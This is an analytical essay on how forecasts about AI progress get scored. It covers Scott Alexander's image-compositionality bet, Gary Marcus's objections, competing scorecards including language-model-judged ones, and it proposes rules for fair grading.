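Surge AI also showed raters the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Raters put the llama's bell around its neck or on its snout, and mistook the raven's key for a cane or an umbrella in the robot's hand. None mentioned lipstick on the fox. Hiding the prompts is a useful check on graders, who may see a detail because they know to look for it. But this test is stricter than the bet's terms, because a rater can fail to mention a detail that is in the image. Surge AI acknowledged that Alexander might have had sharper images, in which lipstick would be easier to see.

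In another comparison, 20 raters judged Imagen against DALL-E 2 on the same five prompts without knowing which model had made which image. They preferred Imagen on three and DALL-E 2 on two, a much smaller gap than in Alexander's scores, which were three for Imagen and zero for DALL-E 2. Surge AI expected models to pass soon and called itself optimistic about AI, so it probably didn't mark Imagen down out of skepticism.

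Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. Under the terms, Gwern would judge only if the two parties disagreed, but Alexander had announced his win without asking Vitor whether he agreed. Vitor found hundreds of comments discussing the end of a bet he hadn't conceded. The terms also set the test for a particular day in 2025, with no rule for what to do if someone thought a model had passed early.

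### Forecasting a strict grader

In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer systems, with five raters and ten images per prompt. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed. Nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat images passed, as did two of its ten farmer images, although the raters thought even the red balls could have been redder. DALL-E 3 never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

The remaining prompt required an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. In one image the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut was holding the fox, but it was unclear whether the fox wore lipstick. Surge AI showed both images to people who write detailed image descriptions for a living, without telling them the prompt. They described the first fox as floating. In the second image, one of them saw a cherry coming out of the fox's mouth and another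 saw its tongue. Surge AI marked the prompt as failed because neither image met both requirements. A slightly more lenient grader would have counted it as Alexander's third success.

Many forecasters had expected Alexander to win by then. The question in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was whether a model would win during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community forecast listed there, from 85 forecasters, is 90%, but the question resolved as "No". Alexander gives a figure of 62% for unnamed "prediction markets". The two numbers come from different groups and possibly different dates, so they shouldn't be averaged. A forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and one of 62% gets 0.38, both worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

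These forecasters had to predict both how good the models would be and how strict Chen would be. They had evidence about Chen, because Surge AI had published its first grading three months before the Metaculus question opened. In that grading, half the raters had rejected a llama picture over the exact position and nature of a bell. Chen applied the "every particular" standard in the terms much as he had the first time, though some people who lost on the question blamed him. DALL-E 3 clearly failed on the bell and the key, so the forecasters were also too optimistic about the models.

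A single question can't show how much of the error came from each source. Someone who saw a 95% chance that AI would produce a picture good enough for most people, and a 40% chance that Chen would accept such a picture, should have answered 38%. Recording both numbers would have let a scorer grade the forecast about AI separately from the forecast about Chen.

### What the result settled

By December 2024, Alexander thought Google's Imagen 3 deserved three out of five. Someone else who tried the prompts on it gave it four. Alexander tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and let the bet run its full term.

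On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, which got all five right on the first try, according to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and Vitor conceded. Gwern was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, which would make a red ball look more orange. Alexander would have won even if that prompt and one other had failed.

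The result was much better than the terms required. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would have about a 77% chance of winning under the best-of-ten rule, but only one chance in 100,000 of getting all five prompts right on the first try. If we treat the prompts as equally hard, five first-try successes suggest that GPT-4o could draw scenes like these at least 55% of the time, since a model below that rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing this well. Alexander came to agree with the stricter graders about the earlier models, writing that they had been "getting some of them right by coincidence".

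The bet showed that an image generator could draw these scenes by June 2025, contrary to Vitor's prediction. Because the prompts were fixed, neither side could switch to easier or harder ones as the models improved. The deadline also mattered. Vitor said he would have won with a two-year limit, which is plausible because the last formal grading before June 2024 found only two passes.

Judged by the same date, Alexander also got the timing wrong. He had first expected the mistakes to disappear within a few months, but by the standard he eventually accepted, they took between two and a half and three years. In *My Bet* he predicted more specifically, partly as a joke about his own habit of extrapolating, that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and that it would solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 arrived on time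 but got two out of five. A scorer who recorded only the bet would give Alexander one win and overlook both failed forecasts.

The bet also didn't test why image generators improved. *My Bet* has the subtitle "AI Size Solves Flubs", but the terms allowed any kind of model. GPT-4o differed from DALL-E 2 in more than size, because OpenAI had built image generation into the language model itself instead of using a separate image generator. Alexander's win is therefore good evidence that ordinary progress was enough, but much weaker evidence that making models bigger was enough.

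### Marcus's objection

Marcus had criticised the bet since Alexander's early claim of victory. Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, accepted that Alexander might have won, but thought that five prompts with ten tries each proved almost nothing. He also objected that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best one, which makes a lucky result more likely. (The terms did allow Alexander to pick the model.)

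He recommended an existing test called Winoground instead, in which a system has to match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90%, and none of the models tested did much better than chance. With 1,600 items, Winoground would have given far more reliable statistics than the bet. But it tests whether a system can match existing pictures with captions, and the bet was about drawing new pictures. Google didn't give Marcus or Winoground's creators access to Imagen, so they couldn't try either kind of test on it.

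Alexander replied that he stood by his claim to have found "some evidence" of progress, but he agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how sure anyone should be after five examples. He had explicitly declined in his post to say that Imagen had fully mastered compositionality.

Alexander was less careful in July 2025. He began his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", though the bet's terms don't mention mastery. The next day, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accused him of a motte and bailey, which means proving a modest claim and then behaving as if you had proved a much bolder one. The modest claim, which Marcus accepted, was that GPT-4o could draw the five scenes, and the bolder one was that it had mastered composition.

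Marcus thought the prompts were poor evidence for the bold claim because they had been public for three years, long enough for a developer to train on them. But he also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. This is some evidence against the training explanation, because the scene wasn't one of the bet's prompts.

GPT-4o did much worse on a harder prompt. Marcus asked for a stage with five characters in a fixed order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also made mistakes when Marcus asked it to label the parts of an object. He said he found half a dozen clear failures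 in less than an hour.

Alexander had also found a failure, with his fox and its newspaper, so he and Vitor agreed that GPT-4o failed on complicated prompts, but they disagreed about what the failures meant. Alexander argues that Vitor had attributed the original mistakes to something missing from this whole kind of system, and that better pattern-matching then fixed them. On this view, the five-legged dog is just the next step in the cycle of criticism he had described in 2022.

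This is a good argument against the claim that the *original* mistakes were AI-complete. If they had been, a model that was still far from human-level in general shouldn't have been able to draw all five scenes on its first try. But Vitor had written "truly solving", and he can still say that a model which fails to follow a longer prompt hasn't done that. He made roughly this point when he conceded, saying he had been a bit too pessimistic about progress but that composition was still one of the main weaknesses of current models.

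Failure on longer prompts doesn't show that GPT-4o lacks the ability altogether. Suppose a model meets any single requirement in a prompt 90% of the time. It will get everything right in 73% of prompts with three requirements, but in only 35% of prompts with ten. Marcus's stage has about ten, so a model like this would fail it four times in a row about 18% of the time. His result is therefore compatible with a model that has the ability and occasionally slips. To find out whether this describes GPT-4o, someone would have to test it on many new prompts of different lengths, see how quickly its accuracy falls as they get longer, and ask human illustrators to draw the same scenes. Marcus would have a stronger case if the illustrators did almost as well with ten requirements as with three.

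### The forecast for the end of 2027

Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander another bet. He predicted that failures like these would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and gave "limitations inherent in LLMs" as the reason.

This claim is easier to score than most of his earlier claims about failures, because it has a date and he had just shown what he meant by "easy". A scorer could reasonably require six failures within an hour, each obvious to a teenager, since that was how he had described his own. But, as with the bet he had offered on GPT-4, he set no limit on how complicated a prompt could be. A fairer test would allow only prompts with no more requirements than the one with five characters on the stage. He also gave no probability. His explanation needs separate evidence, because failures that remain in 2027 might come from the way a model renders images and not from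 anything inherent in language models.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of Marcus's 2025 prompts on a 2026 image model. The available comparisons measure other things. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports that Google's Nano Banana 2, which can reason about a request, led a ranking based on which of two pictures people prefer. Its 32-point lead over OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 means people would choose its picture about 55% of the time. But people may prefer the more attractive picture even if it gets part of the prompt wrong, such as the number of heads on a bear. eWeek's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Nano Banana 2* found Nano Banana 2 better at following precise instructions, but tested the models on six everyday tasks, such as a product photo and a headshot.

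A slightly older test suggests that image models still failed at some easy tasks in late 2025. Willison's *GenAI Image Editing Showdown* describes how Shaun Pedicini gave seven models 12 editing tasks. Only one model removed all the brown candies from a glass bowl. This gives Marcus only modest support, because editing a photo is a different task from composing a scene.

Running his stage prompt on a current model would take a few minutes, but a pass would be hard to interpret because he published the prompt in 2025. A better test of his forecast would use new prompts of the same length, kept private until the end of 2027.

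## How existing scorecards reach their verdicts

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting rapid technological progress, reported in 2010 that 86% of his predictions for 2009 had come true. Luu reviewed the same predictions in 2022 and put the figure at 7%. Kurzweil rated 115 of the 147 predictions "entirely correct" and 12 "essentially correct". Counting only the "entirely correct" ones would still give him 78%, so generous partial credit explains little of the gap. He and Luu must have disagreed about what most of the predictions meant, or about what the world was like in 2009.

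People who score predictions about language models also reach very different totals, depending on which claims they count and how they judge them. The largest scorecard covers 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus. In March 2026 David Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract them from the 474 posts Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022, and to score them against the evidence available on 2 March. Goldblatt concluded in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) that Marcus does best when his criticisms are specific and technical. Marcus gave himself seven out of seven for his 2024 predictions, while Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, gave the same predictions 3.25 points.

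Several scorecards cover proponents or the field in general. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them in the next. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks predictions by well-known people. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI overtakes people by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their story.

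| Predictions | Who chose them | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's for 2009 | Kurzweil | Kurzweil | 86% |
| The same | Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Marcus's posts, 2022–2026 | Language models | Language models | "More right than wrong" |
| Marcus's for 2024 | Marcus | Marcus | 7 of 7 |
| The same | Marcus | Habryka | 3.25 of 7 |
| Ed Zitron's | ChatGPT, then Luu | Luu | Wrong on nearly everything |
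| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | The report's writers | The report's writers | 48% or 57% |
| Famous AI forecasts | AI Forecast Ledger | AI Forecast Ledger | 1 of 5 |
| AI 2027's for 2025 | The AI 2027 group | The AI 2027 group | About 65% of the forecast pace |

### Choosing the claims

AI Forecast Ledger aims to log "the loudest public predictions about AI". By 15 August 2026, it had settled five of its 12 forecasts. It scored the forecast of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad as a hit and the other four as misses: Hinton's about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's about an AI smarter than any person, and Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.

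We can't infer much about AI forecasters in general from a record of one correct prediction out of five. Extreme predictions attract more attention than cautious ones and are less likely to come true, so a list of widely noticed predictions will contain many misses.

Because only five forecasts are settled, the total also changes a great deal if a judge reads one of them differently. Hinton's forecast wasn't due yet if the judge counts his ten-year hedge. Altman wrote only that we "may see" agents join the workforce, which no outcome can prove wrong. A judge who dropped both forecasts would count one correct out of three. If the judge also accepted Amodei's statement that his forecast had come true inside Anthropic, the count would be two out of three.

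Luu became interested in Zitron's record after seeing a Reddit post that mocked it. The post came from a forum for people who want AI to advance faster, and Luu couldn't tell whether its author had chosen the predictions fairly, so he checked for himself. He came to think the author hadn't picked particularly bad ones. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He threw out some predictions because he thought ChatGPT had misread Zitron. Most of these would have counted as misses on ChatGPT's reading, so removing them mostly helped Zitron.

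This isn't a random sample, because ChatGPT may find famous predictions more easily than obscure ones. For his earlier review of futurists, Luu instead read whole books and stopped once an author started to repeat himself. He says that with Zitron he would have stopped after a few predictions.

Almost any judge would count some of the misses Luu reports as misses. Google forecast that its Gemini assistant would have 500 million users by the end of the year, and Zitron called this so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu treats language like this as a claim of near-certainty, in some cases 99.9999%. Zitron never gave such a figure, but the exact figure makes little difference to a Brier score, since a miss scores 0.90 at 95% confidence and 1.00 at 99.9999%.

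Other cases require more interpretation. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", citing an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Luu admits that someone could still say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet, though he doesn't think that fits the spirit of what Zitron said. He also points out that Zitron's reasoning was wrong, because Meta was growing quickly when Zitron said it had run out of ways to grow.

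### Easy, repeated and dropped claims

The Reddit post said Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, and counted this as a miss. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did the latter, so the prediction came true.

Luu nevertheless left this prediction out. OpenAI itself projected that its costs would exceed its revenue, and a company in that position has to find money or fail. Luu calls such a prediction nearly tautological and thinks it would have been reasonable to give it a probability of 99.9% or more. Someone who believed OpenAI had a great future could have made the same prediction, so its success is no evidence for Zitron's view that OpenAI is doomed.

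Near-tautologies can hide a very bad record. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions on disputed questions at 95% confidence and all of them fail. The average Brier score is 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If the forecaster adds 90 near-certain predictions that all come true, the average falls to about 0.09.

Simple percentages have the same weakness. For example, if a forecaster gets three out of ten bold predictions right, different scorers may count the rest of the record differently.

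| What the scorer counts | Right | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten bold predictions | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Those ten and 20 easy ones, of which 19 came true | 22 | 30 | 73% |
| The same 30, plus 30 repeats of one failed prediction | 22 | 60 | 37% |
| The same 30, minus five misses that the scorer considers too vague | 22 | 25 | 88% |

All four scorers could defend their rules. The third may think someone who repeats a failed prediction every week should be marked down more than someone who made it once, and the fourth may believe the five misses were too vague to grade. But a reader who sees only "88%" can't tell that the forecaster got most of the bold predictions wrong.

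Luu's exclusions hurt Zitron's score by removing near-tautologies, which would have counted as hits, but help it by leaving out false statements about the past, such as the "trapped in amber" one.

Goldblatt's dataset contains many easy claims. In a Hacker News discussion of the dataset, a reader listed entries that were vague, obvious or merely opinion. One was "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Another was that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, isn't sentient, which many people believe but no test could confirm. The dataset gives each of these the same weight as a forecast about the future of the AI industry.

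It also contains a lot of repetition, which is unavoidable when someone splits 474 posts into 2,218 claims. The models marked 57% of the 120 claims about hallucination as supported and 41% of the 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. The hallucination claims can't all be separate discoveries about language models. Merging equivalent claims would reduce this problem, but two posts written a year apart might describe different models. If hallucinations became rarer during that year, the first post could be right and the second wrong.

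Some of Marcus's claims that look easy now may have been controversial when he made them, so his critics can't fairly complain about all of them. A scorer should judge how easy a claim was by what people expected at the time, which is hard to do from memory once everyone knows the result.

### Credit for being partly right

The State of AI Report made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 that have since come due. Of these, 33 were hits, 13 were partial successes and 23 were misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial successes count as misses, 57% if each counts as half a hit, and 67% if each counts as a full hit.

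The treatment of partial successes matters much more for the latest predictions. Of the ten made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial successes and three were misses. The score is therefore 20% if partial successes count as misses, 45% if they count as half, and 70% if they count as hits. The State of AI Report gives partial credit when a predicted event happens on a different scale, when a predicted trend happens through a different company, or when a number comes close to a threshold without crossing it. These partial successes aren't equally useful to a reader. An investor who backs the right trend through the wrong company may lose everything, while one who expected $1 billion in sales and got $900 million has little reason to be disappointed.

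The people who wrote the predictions also grade them, but they follow good rules. They set a deadline of about a year, don't edit the wording afterwards, and publish a reason with each verdict so that readers can dispute it. They also still count a prediction as wrong if it comes true after the deadline. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this wrong in 2019 and kept that verdict even though chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022.

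It's harder to say whether 48% is good. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of its predictions are about unlikely events. This is reasonable, but the predictions came without probabilities. If informed outsiders had given each one a 20% chance, we would expect about 14 hits, so 33 would be outstanding. At 50% we would expect about 35, so 33 would be unremarkable.

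The breakdown by topic is less reliable than the overall figure. Predictions about industry scored 75% with half credit, and those about investment scored 38%. But only four predictions were about investment, so turning one miss into a hit would raise that score to 63%.

The AI 2027 group scored partial success by measuring how far reality had moved towards each forecast. Suppose a test score was forecast to rise from 60% to 80% within a year, but only reached 73%. A yes-or-no scorecard would count this as a miss, just as if the score had stayed at 60%. Measured as a share of the forecast gain, the result is 65%, because the score rose by 13 of the 20 points forecast.

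This method preserves useful information, but an average over several measures can hide big differences. If one measure moved at 130% of the forecast pace and another didn't move at all, the average would also be 65%. And 65% of the pace doesn't mean the forecast is 65% right. AI 2027 covers 32 months from its publication to the end of 2027. If everything happened at 65% of the forecast pace, the same events would take about 49 months and finish in spring 2029, so a forecast that they would happen by the end of 2027 would be wrong by more than a year.

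The group's result doesn't show that skeptics forecast better, either. Someone who expected no progress in 2025 would have been further off. A scorer would need skeptics' forecasts for the same measures to tell who came closer.

### The inversion test

In 2025, Marcus asked Habryka to criticise his claim to have got seven out of seven predictions right. Habryka wrote an opposite for nearly every prediction and judged whether the original or the opposite fitted 2024 better. He then gave each prediction between zero and one point.

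| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's opposite | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than 7 or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies don't have to keep cutting prices to compete | 1 |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage over rivals) for anyone | Leading companies can earn a lot without worrying much about rivals | 0.8 |
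| No robust solution to hallucinations | None written | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost no adoption, or some of the fastest in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high returns, with very few or very many companies sharing the profits | 0.1 |

Habryka thought that someone could argue for four points, and that five would be a real stretch.

The test is useful because it makes the scorer describe what failure would have looked like. When Habryka tried this for corporate adoption, he couldn't think of any technology that companies had adopted faster than AI. If AI's adoption still counts as "modest", he argued, nothing could have proved the prediction wrong. Marcus replied that many companies had only tried AI, which he didn't count as adoption, and that surveys had found companies disappointed with the returns. Habryka accepted that one year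 was too short to tell whether adoption would last. A stricter scorer might therefore have left the prediction open instead of giving it zero.

The result also depends on how strong an opposite the scorer writes. The opposite of "very little moat" could be that some companies have a real advantage, but Habryka's version was that some companies are so secure that they needn't worry much about rivals. Reality was somewhere between that and Marcus's prediction, which helped Marcus. Habryka noted that the leading companies had stayed the same for years, so the weaker opposite might well have scored better than the prediction. Marcus also predicted a narrow range for the number of models, and the opposite was any number outside it. Eleven models would have been enough to make him wrong, and Habryka counted more than 20.

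They disagreed most sharply about whether 2024 had brought a massive advance. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 that year, but it released one reasoning model, o1, and announced another, o3. Habryka considered such models about the biggest advance since the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If the words in brackets define a massive advance, Marcus was right and his total rises to 4.25, but if they only give an example, Habryka's zero is defensible.

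Marcus objected that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when almost everyone thought it was about to arrive. Habryka doubted that people had expected it so soon. Another reader found a prediction market that supports Marcus. In January 2024, it put the chance of GPT-5 appearing before January 2025 at 76%. A forecaster who agreed with the market would have got a Brier score of 0.58 on the question. On the reading Marcus prefers, his prediction may therefore have been the boldest on the list, but he got no credit for it.

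The inversion test doesn't account for difficulty. The prediction about hallucinations got a full point, although probably few people expected anyone to solve the problem within a year. If we drop it as too easy and accept Marcus's reading of the GPT-5 prediction, he gets 3.25 out of 6, or 54%, compared with Habryka's 46%.

### Language models as judges

Goldblatt disclosed that language models had produced all of his verdicts and that no person had checked them. In the discussion on frontpage, he said Claude had scored the claims using its own judgment and recorded no reasons or sources. ChatGPT ran a more conservative check by grouping claims into 164 themes and comparing them with material AI companies had published.

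One reader asked why Claude had marked as supported a claim that Tesla's product names, such as "Autopilot", mislead customers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that official investigations and documented crashes support the claim, but he admitted that the dataset includes none of this evidence, so for now it was just "Claude said so". He called the dataset "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

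Human judges make mistakes too. The same reader questioned Claude's verdict on a claim that Level 2 self-driving can't handle real-world complexity, and suggested that the robotaxi company Waymo would disagree. But Waymo's driverless taxis aren't Level 2 systems, which need a human driver to supervise them.

HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true or false. ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time. Guessing would get half of them right, so the researchers also express this as 60% of the way from guessing to perfection. They asked each question ten times in exactly the same words, and for some claims ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

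Even if a judge's mistakes are random, they can distort a total. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time about both true and false claims. If 90% of a person's claims are true, the judge will mark 74% as true, and if only 10% are true, the judge will mark 26% as true. The mistakes make good records look worse and bad records look better. (Goldblatt's models may have been more or less accurate than this, since they judged different claims and could give verdicts other than true and false.)

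Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer would reduce random mistakes, but it wouldn't remove bias. The models' own confidence ratings don't help much either, because they are high for most verdicts, including many that other models reject. Goldblatt points out that his two models agreed about the main groups of claims, such as those on security flaws and the bubble. This is somewhat reassuring, but both models learned from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

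The evidence ChatGPT used could also be biased. AI companies have little reason to publish documents that confirm their critics' complaints, though they do admit some problems, such as security flaws. A true claim that companies prefer not to discuss might therefore look unsupported.

Using language models to judge Marcus is also circular, because one of his main claims is that they are unreliable. If he is right, the models' verdict that he is mostly right is weak evidence. Goldblatt acknowledged the problem and said he had no good answer beyond letting people check the public data. A reader replied that he was asking others to do work he should have done himself. Checking every claim would take a very long time, but Goldblatt could have had people recheck 100 chosen at random. If they had disagreed with the models on 20 of these, he would have known the rate of disagreement to within about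 eight percentage points.

Luu also used language models, but he made the decisions himself. ChatGPT suggested predictions, and he read the posts. Before publishing, he used ChatGPT and Claude to check his facts, and both found minor errors, which he corrected. ChatGPT found everything Claude did and more, but it also flagged jokes. A reader pointed out that Luu had scored a prediction as being about GPT-5 when Zitron probably meant GPT-4.5, an error neither model seems to have caught. Luu expects his review still contains several errors. He thinks the job needs a team of people who score the predictions independently, but doubts anyone would want to put in that much effort.

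### Safe claims around a bold one

Goldblatt himself called Marcus's overall accuracy "a distraction". In the frontpage discussion, he said Marcus's specific technical criticisms were sharp, but that the evidence was strongest against the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall. Marcus made those claims more and more often, even as the evidence against them grew.

Several readers thought this pattern explained how someone can be mostly right and still mislead people. One said Marcus connects undeniable claims, such as that language models make mistakes, to grand predictions that nobody can disprove, such as that everything will crash. Another said even the biggest AI enthusiasts agree with most of his individual claims.

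An overall score hides this pattern because it gives the bold claim so little weight. The 63 bubble claims make up less than 3% of Goldblatt's dataset, so Marcus's score would have been at most three points lower if they had all turned out false than if they had all been true. Yet one reader said Marcus is known mainly for predicting a crash.

Safe claims support a bold one only if they are more likely to be true when the bold claim is true. Suppose people who expected an AI crash and people who didn't both gave a 95% chance that language models would still hallucinate in 2026. If the models do hallucinate then, that doesn't change the odds of a crash, and neither would a hundred more correct statements about hallucination. Marcus could argue that hallucinations make a crash more likely because customers won't keep paying for unreliable products, but that is a separate prediction about customers,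 which the statements about hallucination don't test.

Proponents can build a record in the same way. Someone could correctly predict every year that test scores will rise and prices will fall, and cite this record as evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030. Many skeptics expected higher scores and lower prices too, so these successes are weak evidence for the AGI prediction.

One reader proposed linking claims into chains and giving less credit for true claims that support a false one. This would reveal the pattern, but it would underrate the true claims. Marcus's reports of security flaws are no less accurate if AI shares keep rising, and a company deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its email needs to know about them. Reporting the verdict on the bold claim separately would be simpler, and no number of correct smaller claims could then outweigh it.

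Verdicts on bold claims are also the most likely to change. Goldblatt's models scored the bubble claims on the evidence available in early March 2026. Models could have scored the same claims differently after the market fell that November, when Marcus thought the bubble might have popped. "Contradicted" was also the wrong verdict for any claim that the bubble would pop eventually.

### Questions chosen before the answers

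The Forecasting Research Institute avoided many of these problems by choosing its questions before collecting forecasts. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were mostly experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. They gave numerical forecasts for events over the next few years and for the risk of disasters by 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

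In 2025 the institute compared the short-term forecasts with what had happened. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the MATH problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

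Nobody could drop a question after seeing the answer or add an easy one to improve their average. But the four AI results all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they aren't independent successes for the experts. Anyone who expected that improvement would have done well on all four, much as one repeated claim can produce many hits in Goldblatt's dataset.

The tournament also included questions on other subjects, such as the cost of climate technology, where participants tended to expect too much progress. Across all the questions that had come due, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about AI. We therefore can't use their record up to 2025 to decide whether to trust the people who gave extinction a 3% chance or those who gave it 0.38%.

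## What a fair scoring procedure needs

The Forecasting Research Institute could choose its questions first because it was collecting new forecasts. Nobody can do that for claims that Marcus, Musk or Amodei published years ago. But a scorer can set rules for handling these claims before looking up any outcomes, and publish the rules so that others can check whether the scorer followed them.

### Choosing the claims

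The scorer first needs a sampling rule that doesn't depend on how the claims turned out. One option is to take the 20 skeptics and 20 proponents whom newspapers quoted most often about language models in 2021, collect everything they published or said in recorded interviews over the next three years, and draw passages at random until each camp has 50 separate claims. A random draw includes claims that got little attention as well as famous ones. If someone repeated a claim, the scorer keeps the earliest version.

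The scorer should choose people by how well known they were in 2021. Some people are famous now because a bold prediction of theirs came true, so a list based on today's reputations would make whichever camp has more such people look more accurate than it was.

The scorer then copies each claim in its original words, with the date, the surrounding paragraphs and, for an interview, the question. People who quoted Hinton left out his remark that radiology might take ten years, not five, and people who quoted de Freitas's post about scale left out "innovative data". Both omissions changed what the speaker seemed to have claimed.

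### Working out what a claim meant

Next, coders read each passage with the author's name and employer removed, and list the meanings a reasonable reader could have given it at the time. Half the coders should be skeptics and half proponents. Hiding the name makes it harder for them to read an ally generously and an opponent literally. Coders should normally leave out any meaning that would make the forecast already true when the author made it, since people rarely mean to predict something that has already happened.

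*Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (Tetlock, 2015) proposed a similar procedure for newspaper columnists. The plan was to have politically balanced panels of readers turn vague statements into probabilities, publish the results and invite the columnists to correct them. For example, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had written that the risks "tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets". The panel's estimates of what he meant ran from 70% to 99%, and Tetlock used the middle, about 85%. Superforecasters put the chance of the same event at 72%.

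Using the middle of the range can decide who wins. If inflation stayed below target, Summers would get a Brier score of 0.02 at 85%, beating the superforecasters' 0.08. At 70% he would get 0.09 and narrowly lose. A scorer should therefore report the score at both ends of the range as well as in the middle.

Tetlock's proposal did this for claims by four well-known commentators, which shows that readers can do the conversion. It is weaker evidence that anyone can keep doing it on a large scale. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* describes a $500,000 grant made in March 2016 for this project and another. Open Philanthropy gave only a 50% chance that Tetlock's team would convert even five more statements by the end of that year.

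The author should get to comment after the coders have finished. An author can add a reading or point to an earlier text that rules one out, but shouldn't be able to delete a reading just by saying "I didn't mean that", because readers can understand something very different from what the author meant. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *Value of precision* how US military planners privately gave the 1961 invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, then told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were favourable. A scorer who used only the planners' explanation would have judged them well calibrated, though the president had received a much more optimistic forecast.

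When the coders have listed several readings of a claim, the judges grade it on each. Only readings that at least a quarter of the coders accepted count toward the score, so a single eccentric coder can't make a clear claim look ambiguous. If the verdicts on those readings all agree, the claim counts as true or false accordingly. Otherwise, it counts as ungradeable.

### Deadlines, judges and reference forecasts

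The scorer also needs a table that turns time phrases into dates. "Next year" could mean by 31 December of the following year, "soon" could mean within two years, and "a few years" could mean within three. When someone gives a range, the scorer uses the later end. The scorer checks claims with no time phrase after two, five and ten years, because otherwise a claim that something will "never" happen could only be counted as a miss.

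Two judges, one from each camp, should grade every claim without seeing each other's verdicts. Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% for the same predictions show how much can depend on a single judge. The scorer should publish how often the two judges agree, corrected for chance. Suppose each judge marks 24 of 40 claims as true, and they agree on 32. They agree 80% of the time, but two judges who each marked 60% of claims as true at random would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides their improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.58. The scorer should also publish the eight disagreements. If the skeptic was harsher on every disputed claim by a proponent, the judges probably disagreed because of their sympathies rather than because the claims were hard to grade.

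Each claim also needs a simple reference forecast, based only on what people knew at the time. This could be last year's gain repeated for a test score, or how often such events happen for a dramatic event. Such forecasts can be hard to beat. The experts in Tetlock's 2005 book made about 28,000 predictions and, as Open Philanthropy notes, usually did worse than simple extrapolation.

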